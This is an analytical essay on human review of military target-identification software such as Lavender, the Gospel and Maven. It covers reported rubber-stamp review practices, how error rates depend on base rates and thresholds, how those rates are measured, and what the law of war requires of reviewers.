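# Human review of automated target identification when the error rate is known

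## Automated target identification and the person who approves it

Automated target identification is the use of software to mark people, objects or places as probable military targets, based on sensor or intelligence data. Each output naming a possible target is called a flag. In the Israeli and American systems that have come to light, a person, called the reviewer, must accept or reject each flag before it can lead to an attack. The software is therefore a decision-support system rather than a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. Israel has used such software in Gaza since 2021, and the United States relied on it in its 2026 war with Iran.

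All automated target identification software makes mistakes, and the armed force using it sometimes knows roughly what share of its flags are wrong. The reviewer's job is then to catch those flags before they lead to a strike on the wrong person or building. The reviewer's ability to do this depends largely on the kind of flag.

### Scores, lists and boxes

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) is the Israeli military's system for flagging buildings and other structures. In a December 2024 investigation republished by the NZ Herald, Washington Post reporters describe it as machine-learning software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms. These take in intercepted communications, satellite footage and social network data, and produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal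 digging. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli army chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and the machine produced 100 a day.

Lavender, a second Israeli system, scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool based on the same technology, uses a method called "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, developers give the algorithm data on people the military already suspects of militancy and on a much larger population whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds characteristics the suspects share and scores everyone else by how closely they resemble them. Characteristics that could raise a score reportedly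 include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses.

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, its computer-vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video, which then appear inside a yellow box on the user's screen.

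### What a reviewer can check by looking

When software draws a yellow box around an object and flags it as a missile launcher, a reviewer can check the flag against the same image the software used. Even without knowing how the software works, the reviewer can see that a flagged launcher is actually a water truck, provided the image is sharp enough and there is time to study it.

A reviewer cannot check a score of 87 for a named man by looking at a picture, because a picture does not show membership of an armed group. Analysts using the Israeli system could click through to the information behind a prediction, the Post's sources said, though senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. If an analyst finds that the score rose because the man changed phones three times, the analyst can confirm the phone changes but needs intelligence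 that the software did not use to establish whether he is a fighter. Human Rights Watch adds that many of the characteristics used in scoring are lawful behaviour, and that people in a war zone have ordinary reasons to change phones and move house.

The two kinds do not correspond exactly to people and things. An image shows what an object looks like but reveals little about its current use. For example, US intelligence maps reportedly failed to show that a former military site in Minab, Iran, had become a school long before a US missile hit it in February 2026. Some buildings are also flagged because of a person linked to them. The Gospel's reported categories include the family homes of suspected militants, and a reviewer cannot tell from an image of the roof whether the suspicion against the owner is sound.

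Systems that flag people by association have spread beyond Gaza. The Spokesman-Review reported in May 2026 on Israeli targeting in Lebanon that draws on phone and other data. A retired Lebanese general told the paper that Israel had had access to much of the country's data for two decades, including records of phone subscribers and vehicle registrations. Israeli officials also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a new classified AI platform that extracts clues to the lives and movements of Iran's leaders. Reviewing such targets is easier than reviewing unknown junior men, since nobody needs a score to establish who a head of state is.

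### Where the review sits

People are involved in more than one of the steps between finding a target and striking it. Before the Gaza war, Israeli analysts kept a "target bank" of precise coordinates. According to the Post's sources, the analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank. In the Maven Smart System, a user validates the software's label, picks the target, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

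Only the early steps involve checking whether the target is what the flag claims. In the later steps, people assume the flag is correct and work out where the target is, which munition to use, and how many bystanders the strike would kill. In Gaza, a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly alerted operators when a marked man entered a given place, often his family home. Soldiers also compared live photographs of people in their homes with the faces in Lavender's database. A match proved that the man was the one listed but could not prove that he belonged on the list, which worried some of the soldiers.

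A wrong flag that gets past the first check will probably get past the later ones too. This is why the reported practice with Lavender has drawn so much attention.

### The Lavender case

The public learned of Lavender, the Israeli army's targeting software, on 3 April 2024 from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which at its peak marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. In earlier wars the army had reserved this kind of targeting for senior commanders and had built the case against each one by hand, which is feasible for a few dozen people.

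The error rate comes from a manual check that intelligence staff made about two weeks into the war, according to the fuller text of the same report in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They reviewed a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. A 10 percent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors. On the basis of this check, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had picked someone.

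That sum is less certain than it looks, partly because it mixes two categories. The sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", but the report treats the other 10 percent as people outside the military wing. Hamas governed the territory, so a police officer could count as correctly identified under one definition and as an error under the other. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that its training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. The threshold also changed. A senior officer whom the report calls B. said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and at some settings the software began to flag civil defence workers and police. A check of several hundred names at one threshold does not establish the error rate among names added by a lower one, and Abraham reports no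 fresh sample for those. The real share of wrong flags could at times have been well above 10 percent.

B. spent about 20 seconds reviewing each name and did dozens a day. At that speed, the entire list of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or about a week for five analysts. B. used the 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice meant that the software had made a mistake.

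Checking that the target is male catches an error only when the person misidentified is female. B. said that the most common error arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check misses all of these cases. It also misses the other errors that the sources listed whenever the person was male: relatives of militants, police and civil defence workers with similar patterns of communication, and men who shared a name and nickname with an operative. A reviewer who spent an hour listening for a man's voice would have done no better than B. did in 20 seconds. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human" and served only to stamp the machine's choice.

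Some of the officers, including B., defended the arrangement. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October. Another officer argued that a senior commander was worth an analyst's time, but that for a junior militant one accepts the margin of error. This position is coherent, but it amounts to deciding in advance that the review will not look for the errors.

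The officers' accounts aren't fully consistent. One of them, E., said that the army bombed junior militants en masse for no more than about two weeks at the start of the war, and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the sweeping approval supposedly came about two weeks in, and another source placed the expansion to "tens of thousands" of names a few weeks after that. These interviews can't establish how many people died because of an unchecked flag.

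### The denial and the later reading

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to conduct independent examinations and verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Its procedures also require an assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target.

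The claim that the system is only a database is hard to believe as it stands. Human Rights Watch reports that in a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The same officer told an audience at Tel Aviv University that his unit ranks the results and sets the threshold, a kind of threshold that databases do not have. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis of the two accounts, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

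The army and the officers could both be right about the second half, because the army describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did in October and November 2023. Units may have skipped the independent examination that the rules demand, but only records of individual decisions could show how often, and outsiders do not have those records. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the same point that nobody can properly judge the claims without full access to the systems.

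The Post's investigation is the closest thing to a second source, and it gives a more varied picture. About 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock, and vetting a flag from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, the military required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to corroborate a Lavender prediction, but it cut this to one at the outset of the war. An intelligence officer told the Post that in some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. That person accepted halving the work in wartime but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

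Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same investigation. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, reports an experiment on how West Point cadets take advice from an algorithm. In a footnote on Lavender, they write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

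They are right about the commanders and, on this evidence, too quick to dismiss the seconds. A range of three minutes to five hours does contradict the idea that 20 seconds was universal. But both the Post and +972 reported the male-only check, and a check of that kind takes seconds. The two explanations are also compatible. By B.'s account, the 20-second check became the protocol because commanders had seen the 90 percent figure and decided to accept it. The reading that emphasizes the commanders' role does shift the blame. If it is correct, the reviewers were carrying out a policy that already allowed for the errors, rather than rushing carelessly, and giving them more time under the same policy would have changed very little.

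Disclosures since then have added witnesses but settled little. In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice with testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). That is four times as many sources as in 2024. But the film does not independently confirm the original report, because it is by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, who wrote that report, and it draws partly on earlier investigations. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reported on 1 October that the army had again denied letting AI select targets. Ben Daniel (2026) goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a polemical essay in +972. He writes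 that when officers approve targets by the thousand, a human signature on each strike indicates very little about who is being killed or on what scale.

### Maven and the war with Iran

People use the name Maven for two things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 as an attempt to sort drone footage with computer vision, because the military had far more footage than its analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that came out of that programme, and Palantir, a data analytics company, builds it. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and NATO allies use the platform. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that about 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

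The war with Iran accounts for much of that growth. By CSIS's count, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and Stanley credits the system with helping to strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. His figure does not separate targets that began as a software flag from targets that analysts already had on file, so it is little help in estimating how many flags anyone had to review. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance.

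Officially, a person checks every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes more warily that officers "supposedly" review every target, and cites a Chatham House researcher's fear that approval could become a formality because people rely too heavily on the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. CSIS is more confident, saying that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. That saves a great deal of labour, but it also leaves about a hundredth as many people to notice mistakes.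 *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians.

Maven's flags are also becoming harder to check by eye. In late 2024 the system gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon has since barred the company after a dispute over permitted uses. Klare writes that with the model, commanders can generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. A reviewer can compare a yellow box with the image inside it, but a target's rank is more like a Lavender score because no image shows the reasons for it.

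That leaves three questions for whoever sets up, runs or audits the review. How many wrong flags must the reviewer stop, and how many may slip through? Can a reviewer do that without seeing what the system based its flag on? Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have all had to write rules for people who supervise fallible machines. Which of those rules would still work when the flag is a man's name and the reviewer has several hundred more to get through before morning?

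## What a known error rate tells a reviewer

The number of wrong flags a reviewer has to stop depends on what share of the flags is wrong, and an accuracy figure often doesn't make that share clear. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, wrote that Israeli intelligence knew Lavender was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants". That could mean that Lavender classified 90% of the population correctly, that it found 90% of the militants, or that 90% of the people it flagged were militants. The figure came from checking a sample of flagged people, so the last meaning is the right one here, and it is the only one of the three that gives the share of flags a reviewer has to stop.

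The gap between these meanings can be very large. Suppose 30,000 people in a population of 500,000 are real targets, and software flags 90% of the targets and leaves 90% of everyone else unflagged. A vendor could fairly call the software 90% accurate, but it would flag 27,000 real targets and 47,000 other people, so nearly two in three flags would be wrong.

### The table of flags and truth

Better software applied to the same population might flag 80% of the targets and 1% of everyone else. Each person is then a flagged target, an unflagged target, a flagged non-target or an unflagged non-target.

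| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24,000 | 4,700 | 28,700 |
| Not flagged | 6,000 | 465,300 | 471,300 |
| Total | 30,000 | 470,000 | 500,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags, here 24,000 of 30,000, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-targets that it leaves unflagged, here 465,300 of 470,000, or 99%. The base rate is the share of real targets in the whole population, here 6%. The reviewer only ever sees the top row of the table, and the number that matters there is the false flag share: 4,700 wrong flags out of 28,700, or 16%. (Statisticians call it the false discovery rate.) One formula links the four:

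false flag share = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) + sensitivity × base rate]

With the numbers above, that is 0.01 × 0.94 ÷ (0.01 × 0.94 + 0.80 × 0.06), which comes to 0.16.

If specificity falls from 99% to 95%, the software still flags 24,000 real targets, but it also flags 23,500 other people. The share of flags that are wrong rises from about one in six to almost half (49%). Non-targets outnumber targets by almost sixteen to one in this population, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. Overall accuracy barely reflects the change, falling only from 97.9% to 94.1%, and software that flagged nobody would still be 94% accurate.

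The base rate matters just as much, and it changes from place to place. Suppose an army takes the software in the table, unchanged, to another city of 500,000 people with only 5,000 real targets. It will flag 4,000 of them and 4,950 other people, so 55% of its flags will be wrong. An error figure from one district therefore can't be relied on in another, and it becomes outdated in the same district as fighters die or leave. In a real war, an army using the software doesn't know the exact base rate because it doesn't already know who all the fighters are.

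An army that investigates a random sample of its flags can measure the false flag share directly, without the formula. The formula is for predicting what will happen somewhere new, or for converting a test result into a false flag share. Both uses require a reliable estimate of specificity, which takes many confirmed non-targets. Pierson (2026) stresses in *Sensing the Threat* that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones in imagery work. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps for the US government. Confirmed negatives are harder to get when the targets are people. If Lavender relies on positive unlabeled learning, as Human Rights Watch believes, its developers would have no confirmed civilians to test on unless they separately confirmed some.

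Test results are also reported in other terms. Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall is another word for sensitivity, and F1 combines the two into one score (their harmonic mean). Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) used F1 to grade language models on sorting people into targets of interest, close associates and bystanders. F1 works for ranking models but is not much use to a reviewer, because a system that misses a third of the targets and never flags the wrong person scores 0.8, as does a system that finds every target and gets a third of its flags wrong.

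### Moving the threshold

The error rate of software such as Lavender, whose scores ran from 1 to 100 by Meyer's account, depends on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the real targets but also more people who merely resemble them. The made-up but plausible values below illustrate this in the invented population.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
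|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99.5% | 18,000 | 2,350 | 12% |
| Middle | 80% | 99% | 24,000 | 4,700 | 16% |
| Low | 90% | 95% | 27,000 | 23,500 | 47% |

A commander who thinks missed fighters are the greater danger will want the low threshold. In the table, going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 3,000 real targets and 18,800 people who are not targets. Of the added names, 86% are wrong, compared with 47% for the list as a whole, because the added names have the lowest scores.

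An error rate applies only at the threshold where it was measured. If an army measures 16% at the middle threshold and then lowers the threshold because it has run short of targets, as officers said happened with Lavender, that figure is no longer valid. Reviewers would expect about one in six of the new names to be wrong, when about six in seven would be.

Output can also grow for other reasons. GZERO Media (2026) cites Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on Project Maven, for the claim that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. The increase may come entirely from faster processing rather than a lower threshold for identifying targets. Even so, reviewers would need to recheck an error rate measured on the original 1,000 before applying it to the other 4,000.

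### Measuring the rate

The usual way to measure a false flag share is to draw flags at random, investigate each one properly, and count the mistakes. If an army checks 300 flags and finds 30 wrong, the best estimate is 10%, but a different 300 would have given a somewhat different count. The standard error measures this variation between samples, and here it is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches roughly two standard errors either way, and with the usual correction for small shares (Wilson's method) it runs from about 7% to 14%. On a list of 37,000 names, between about 2,600 and 5,100 people would be flagged by mistake.

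A narrower interval requires many more checked flags, about 3,500 to estimate a rate of 10% to within one percentage point. Each check can also be slow. The median case in Anthropic's test held 37,000 words of simulated social media content, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. If checking one real flag took that long, the sample of 300 would take 750 hours. An army under pressure will be tempted to check fewer flags or to check them less thoroughly, and less thorough checks will tend to miss errors and make the software look more accurate than it is.

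The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the checkers drew their sample from the flags reviewers are handling now, but both the enemy and the software keep changing. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as opponents modify equipment and practise deception, and that classification rules routinely keep developers from getting the data they need for retraining. A vendor's benchmark is an even weaker guide. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, point out that a model with acceptable scores in a static test may behave very differently in a targeting operation, where it produces thousands of outputs and people have seconds to review each one. They want states to test the model, data, interface, operators and tempo together. That is reasonable, but such a test measures the errors left after review, and a reviewer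 also needs to know the error rate of the flags as they come in.

### Who decided what was true

Every error rate depends on somebody's decision about which flags were right. When the software flags people, that decision depends on the definition of a target. Meyer notes that the data used to train Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers. If trainers label such workers as militants, the software learns to flag people like them, and a checker who uses the same labels will mark those flags as correct.

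Changing the definition of a correct flag can affect the headline error rate more than sampling error does. Of the 300 checked flags, 270 were counted as right because the person had some affiliation with the armed group's wider organisation. If 30 of those 270 are police officers or clerks who do no fighting, changing the definition to "fighter" doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%, even though the software is the same. A larger sample would not have revealed the problem, because it would have used the same definition.

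Objects raise the same difficulty in a milder form. As Pierson explains, an analyst can often work with the label "tank", but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and a wrong answer has legal consequences and risks escalation. The measured error rate will be lower if "tank" counts as correct than if the system must identify the model of tank.

A correct detection can also end in a disputed strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes one from the night in October 2019 when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew the right arm off a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.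 The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

That flag belongs in the table as a correct detection if the question is whether Maven found a vehicle. If the question is whether the vehicle was a lawful target, the flag's place in the table depends on whether the auditor accepts Barakat's account or the military's. An army that scores detections and an outside group that counts dead civilians could report opposite results for the same night, and both would be following their own definitions correctly.

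Sometimes the target file used to check the system is wrong, as it probably was for the school in Minab, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported had stood behind its own wall since 2015. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. Nobody has confirmed that software flagged the building. But if it had, an auditor checking the flag against the old target file would have counted it as correct. Auditors need information that the system did not use, or they will repeat its mistakes and report a low error rate.

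Only artificial data removes the doubt about who the targets are. Anthropic knew who they were in its test because it had generated the people and placed them in fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. It concedes that the simulated posts are not fully realistic, with repetitive and unnatural phrasing, and it uses the scores to compare models rather than to measure how well any of them would do on real people.

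### Maven's published figures

The public record on Maven shows all of these problems. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, written during the war with Iran, gives the figures people usually quote. In US military testing, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figures go back to Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. The analysts were from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and Maven's accuracy varied with conditions.

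Maven's 60% figure does not establish what share of its flags were wrong. "Correctly identified objects 60% of the time" could mean that 60% of Maven's labels were right, which would leave the reviewer with 40% to catch. It could also mean that Maven found and correctly named 60% of the objects in the test images. In that case, many of the other 40% would never reach a reviewer, and the share of wrong flags could be almost anything. The 84% figure doesn't help either, because it measures how well analysts identified objects, not how often they notice that a yellow box is wrong.

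The early accuracy figures for Project Maven look contradictory, perhaps because they measure different things. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that the first algorithm, sent to the Middle East in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time in its early deployment in Somalia. The two theatres differed, and the press figure may have been generous, but both figures could be true of a single system. If a drone films 100 vehicles, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also draws boxes around 85 rocks and bushes, it has found 80% of the vehicles, and more than half of its boxes are wrong. Kraus's figure is the useful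 one for someone reviewing the boxes, because it gives the share that are wrong.

Newer official statements are positive but give no error rate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements the improvement of its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figure and doesn't describe the test. The agency has also launched a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability, which ought to produce a proper figure. *The Maven Program*, a page by the contractor Everforth ECS, quotes the agency's director as saying in 2025 that the user base had more than quadrupled and latency (delay) had improved by 80%. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the 2024 assessment, but it gives no accuracy figure either.

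The improvement is probably real, because computer vision has advanced a great deal since 2024. The 60% figure is therefore not a reliable description of the software used over Iran. But "dramatically better" does not give a reviewer an error rate to plan a shift around. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate because, as Shabibi notes, the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified.

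### A thousand flags a day

If software produces 1,000 flags a day and 10% are wrong, a reviewer who knows that rate can expect about 100 wrong flags a day. The volume is roughly the pace Shoker and Dorsey give for American targeting in Iran, and the 10% is from the Lavender check. The true rate for any system now in service could be higher or lower.

If 10% of 1,000 flags are known to be wrong, the reviewer still does not know which 100 they are. Rejecting 100 flags at random to match the known rate would, on average, throw out 90 right flags and 10 wrong ones. The 900 approved flags would then include 90 wrong ones, so their error rate would still be 10%. The reviewer can use the known rate to decide how closely to check, but needs evidence about each flag to find the wrong ones.

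A reviewer who checks 100 of the flags will find 10 wrong ones on average, but the number will usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance alone. Finding 5 or 15 therefore doesn't show that the software's error rate has changed, and a low count is no reason to review less carefully.

The way errors cluster matters more than chance variation in their number. Suppose that 800 of the day's flags come from clear daylight images and 5% are wrong, while the other 200 come from images taken at night or in bad weather and 30% are wrong. That makes 40 errors in the first group and 60 in the second, so the overall rate is still 10%, which is wrong for both groups. A reviewer who knows only the average will probably spread the effort evenly, but one who knows the breakdown can spend most of the shift on the 200 flags that contain most of the errors. Pierson recalls that the target-recognition programs of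 the 1980s and 1990s were brittle in this way, sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, and argues that any model used for targeting needs validation across sensors, conditions and time.

When a system scores people, its errors cluster around ways of life, such as sharing phones within a family or working in civil defence. These clusters are harder to find than those caused by bad weather because nothing on the screen marks them, and a small sample won't reveal them reliably. If 30 of the 300 checked flags come from one neighbourhood and three of those 30 are wrong, the 95% interval for that neighbourhood's error rate is about 3% to 26%.

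A reviewer could concentrate on flags with low scores, but that only works if somebody has checked what the scores mean. A score of 87 means an 87% chance of being right only if about 87 in every 100 flags with that score turn out to be right. Lavender's reported scores measure resemblance to known militants, which is not a probability. Pierson adds that American intelligence and defence organisations have little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

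Whoever runs the review should give the reviewer the following before the first flag appears:

- The false flag share at the threshold now in use, as a count: "about 100 of today's 1,000 flags are wrong". An accuracy, sensitivity or F1 figure is no substitute.
- The size and date of the sample, and the interval. "Between 70 and 140" is a more honest briefing than "100".
- Who checked the sample, what evidence they had that the software did not, and what they counted as a target. If police officers counted as correct flags, the reviewer has to know, because the law may require rejecting them.
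- The rate for each kind of flag, sensor, place and weather condition that anyone has measured, and a plain statement of which ones nobody has.
- What the wrong flags in the sample had in common. A reviewer who knows that the usual mistake is a phone handed to a relative will ask who is carrying the phone.
- What a score means, and whether anyone has compared the scores with the truth.
- Every change since the sample: a new threshold, a software update, a new source of data, a move to another city. After any of these, the honest entry for the error rate is "unknown" until somebody has checked a fresh sample.

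## What the law of war and military policy ask of the reviewer

The law of war requires the people who approve an attack to verify the target as far as they feasibly can, and to treat a person as a civilian if doubt remains. It does not set an acceptable share of wrong identifications among the targets a system flags.

### Verification and doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military (Article 57). Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, but not for other objects, such as missile launchers. If a family home is flagged and the reviewer can't tell whether fighters are using it, the home counts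 as civilian.

Britain and Australia have ratified the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but both accept that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions.

How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it defined the word as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A twenty-second review may be all that is feasible when a launcher is about to fire. It is much harder to justify for a man who sleeps at home every night, if the only reason to hurry is the number of names still waiting. An army could answer that its analysts are scarce and the war as a whole is urgent, but that answer is weaker if the army itself lengthened the queue by lowering the score at which a person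 becomes a target.

The reviewer also has to verify that the person is a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, holds that in a war against an organised armed group, the group's members lose civilian protection only if their continuing role is to fight. Other civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The United States takes a broader view of membership. Under either view, the "affiliation with Hamas" that the Lavender sample measured is not enough to make someone a lawful target.

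### How certain an attacker must be

Courts and military lawyers usually apply the reasonable commander test, under which an attack is judged by whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have believed that the target was lawful. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used this reasoning in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person when it is unreasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and the information available, that the person is a combatant. A reasonable mistake does not break this rule. But a measured error rate is part of the information available, so a commander who knows that one flag in ten is wrong can't claim to have thought the flags were certain to be right.

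States and lawyers disagree about how strong the belief must be. In guidance from 2009, the ICRC asked for as much certainty as the attacker can reasonably achieve, given the intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to either side. It accepted that this need not match the certainty required by a criminal court. Britain gave the attacker more latitude when it ratified the protocol. In its view, the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information, and it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. Both positions let the required certainty vary with the circumstances, which is realistic but easy to abuse, because an army that badly wants a target can persuade itself that it needs less certainty.

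Until July 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, partly because such a presumption might require more certainty than is possible in war. Since then, it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time "indicates" that they are military objectives. This brings the American position closer to Article 50, but "indicates" leaves open how strong the information must be. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a high Lavender score is enough.

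Some American policies have been stricter than the law. Rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and President Obama's 2013 guidance on counterterrorism strikes away from active war zones required "near certainty" that the target was present. Neither standard has an official percentage.

### Whether a known error rate is itself doubt

If a reviewer knows only that a man is on a list where one name in ten is wrong, there is a 10% chance that he is one of the mistakes. The same is true of everyone else on the list.

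There is a good argument that this already counts as doubt under Article 50. If an army approves all 37,000 names on that basis, it can be practically certain that it has approved attacks on thousands of people who are not targets, even though no single approval looked unreasonable. Article 50 protects each person separately, and it would be strange if people lost that protection because the army could not tell which of them the system had flagged wrongly. Intelligence staff separated the right flags from the wrong ones in the sample by hand, so they could presumably have done the same for at least some of the other names.

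The opposing argument is that every source of intelligence has an error rate. Informants lie, and the Army analysts whom the Pentagon compared with Maven identified objects correctly only 84% of the time, yet nobody concludes that every target an analyst identifies is legally in doubt. On this view, doubt means that something about the particular person does not fit, such as a phone that turns up in the wrong place. If any known error rate counted as doubt, almost no attack would be lawful, which is clearly not what states agreed to. Armies would also have a reason not to measure their software's error rate.

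This second argument shows that not every known error rate amounts to doubt, but a high enough rate still can by itself. In the invented city of the previous section, six in seven of the names added by lowering the threshold were wrong. No reasonable commander could believe from the flag alone that one of those people was a fighter. The law doesn't specify how high the rate must be. The point about rewarding ignorance is also weaker than it seems, because a reasonable commander who applies a tool to thousands of people would want to find out how often it fails, and one who chose not to know would have a poor defence.

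At a 10% error rate, the stronger legal objection to approving flags unchecked comes from Article 57, because its duty to verify applies to every flag, whether or not there is doubt. A known error rate also makes it harder to argue that verification is a formality. The check must be able to catch the likely mistakes. If ten of every hundred flagged names are wrong and three of those ten belong to women, listening for a man's voice removes those three but leaves seven wrong names among 97. The chance that each remaining man was wrongly flagged falls only from 10% to about 7%.

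### What the policies require

The best-known policy is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and training to that standard. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that no agreed definition exists elsewhere either. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't review a target the way an analyst can. But the directive doesn't help an auditor decide whether 20 seconds of review was appropriate.

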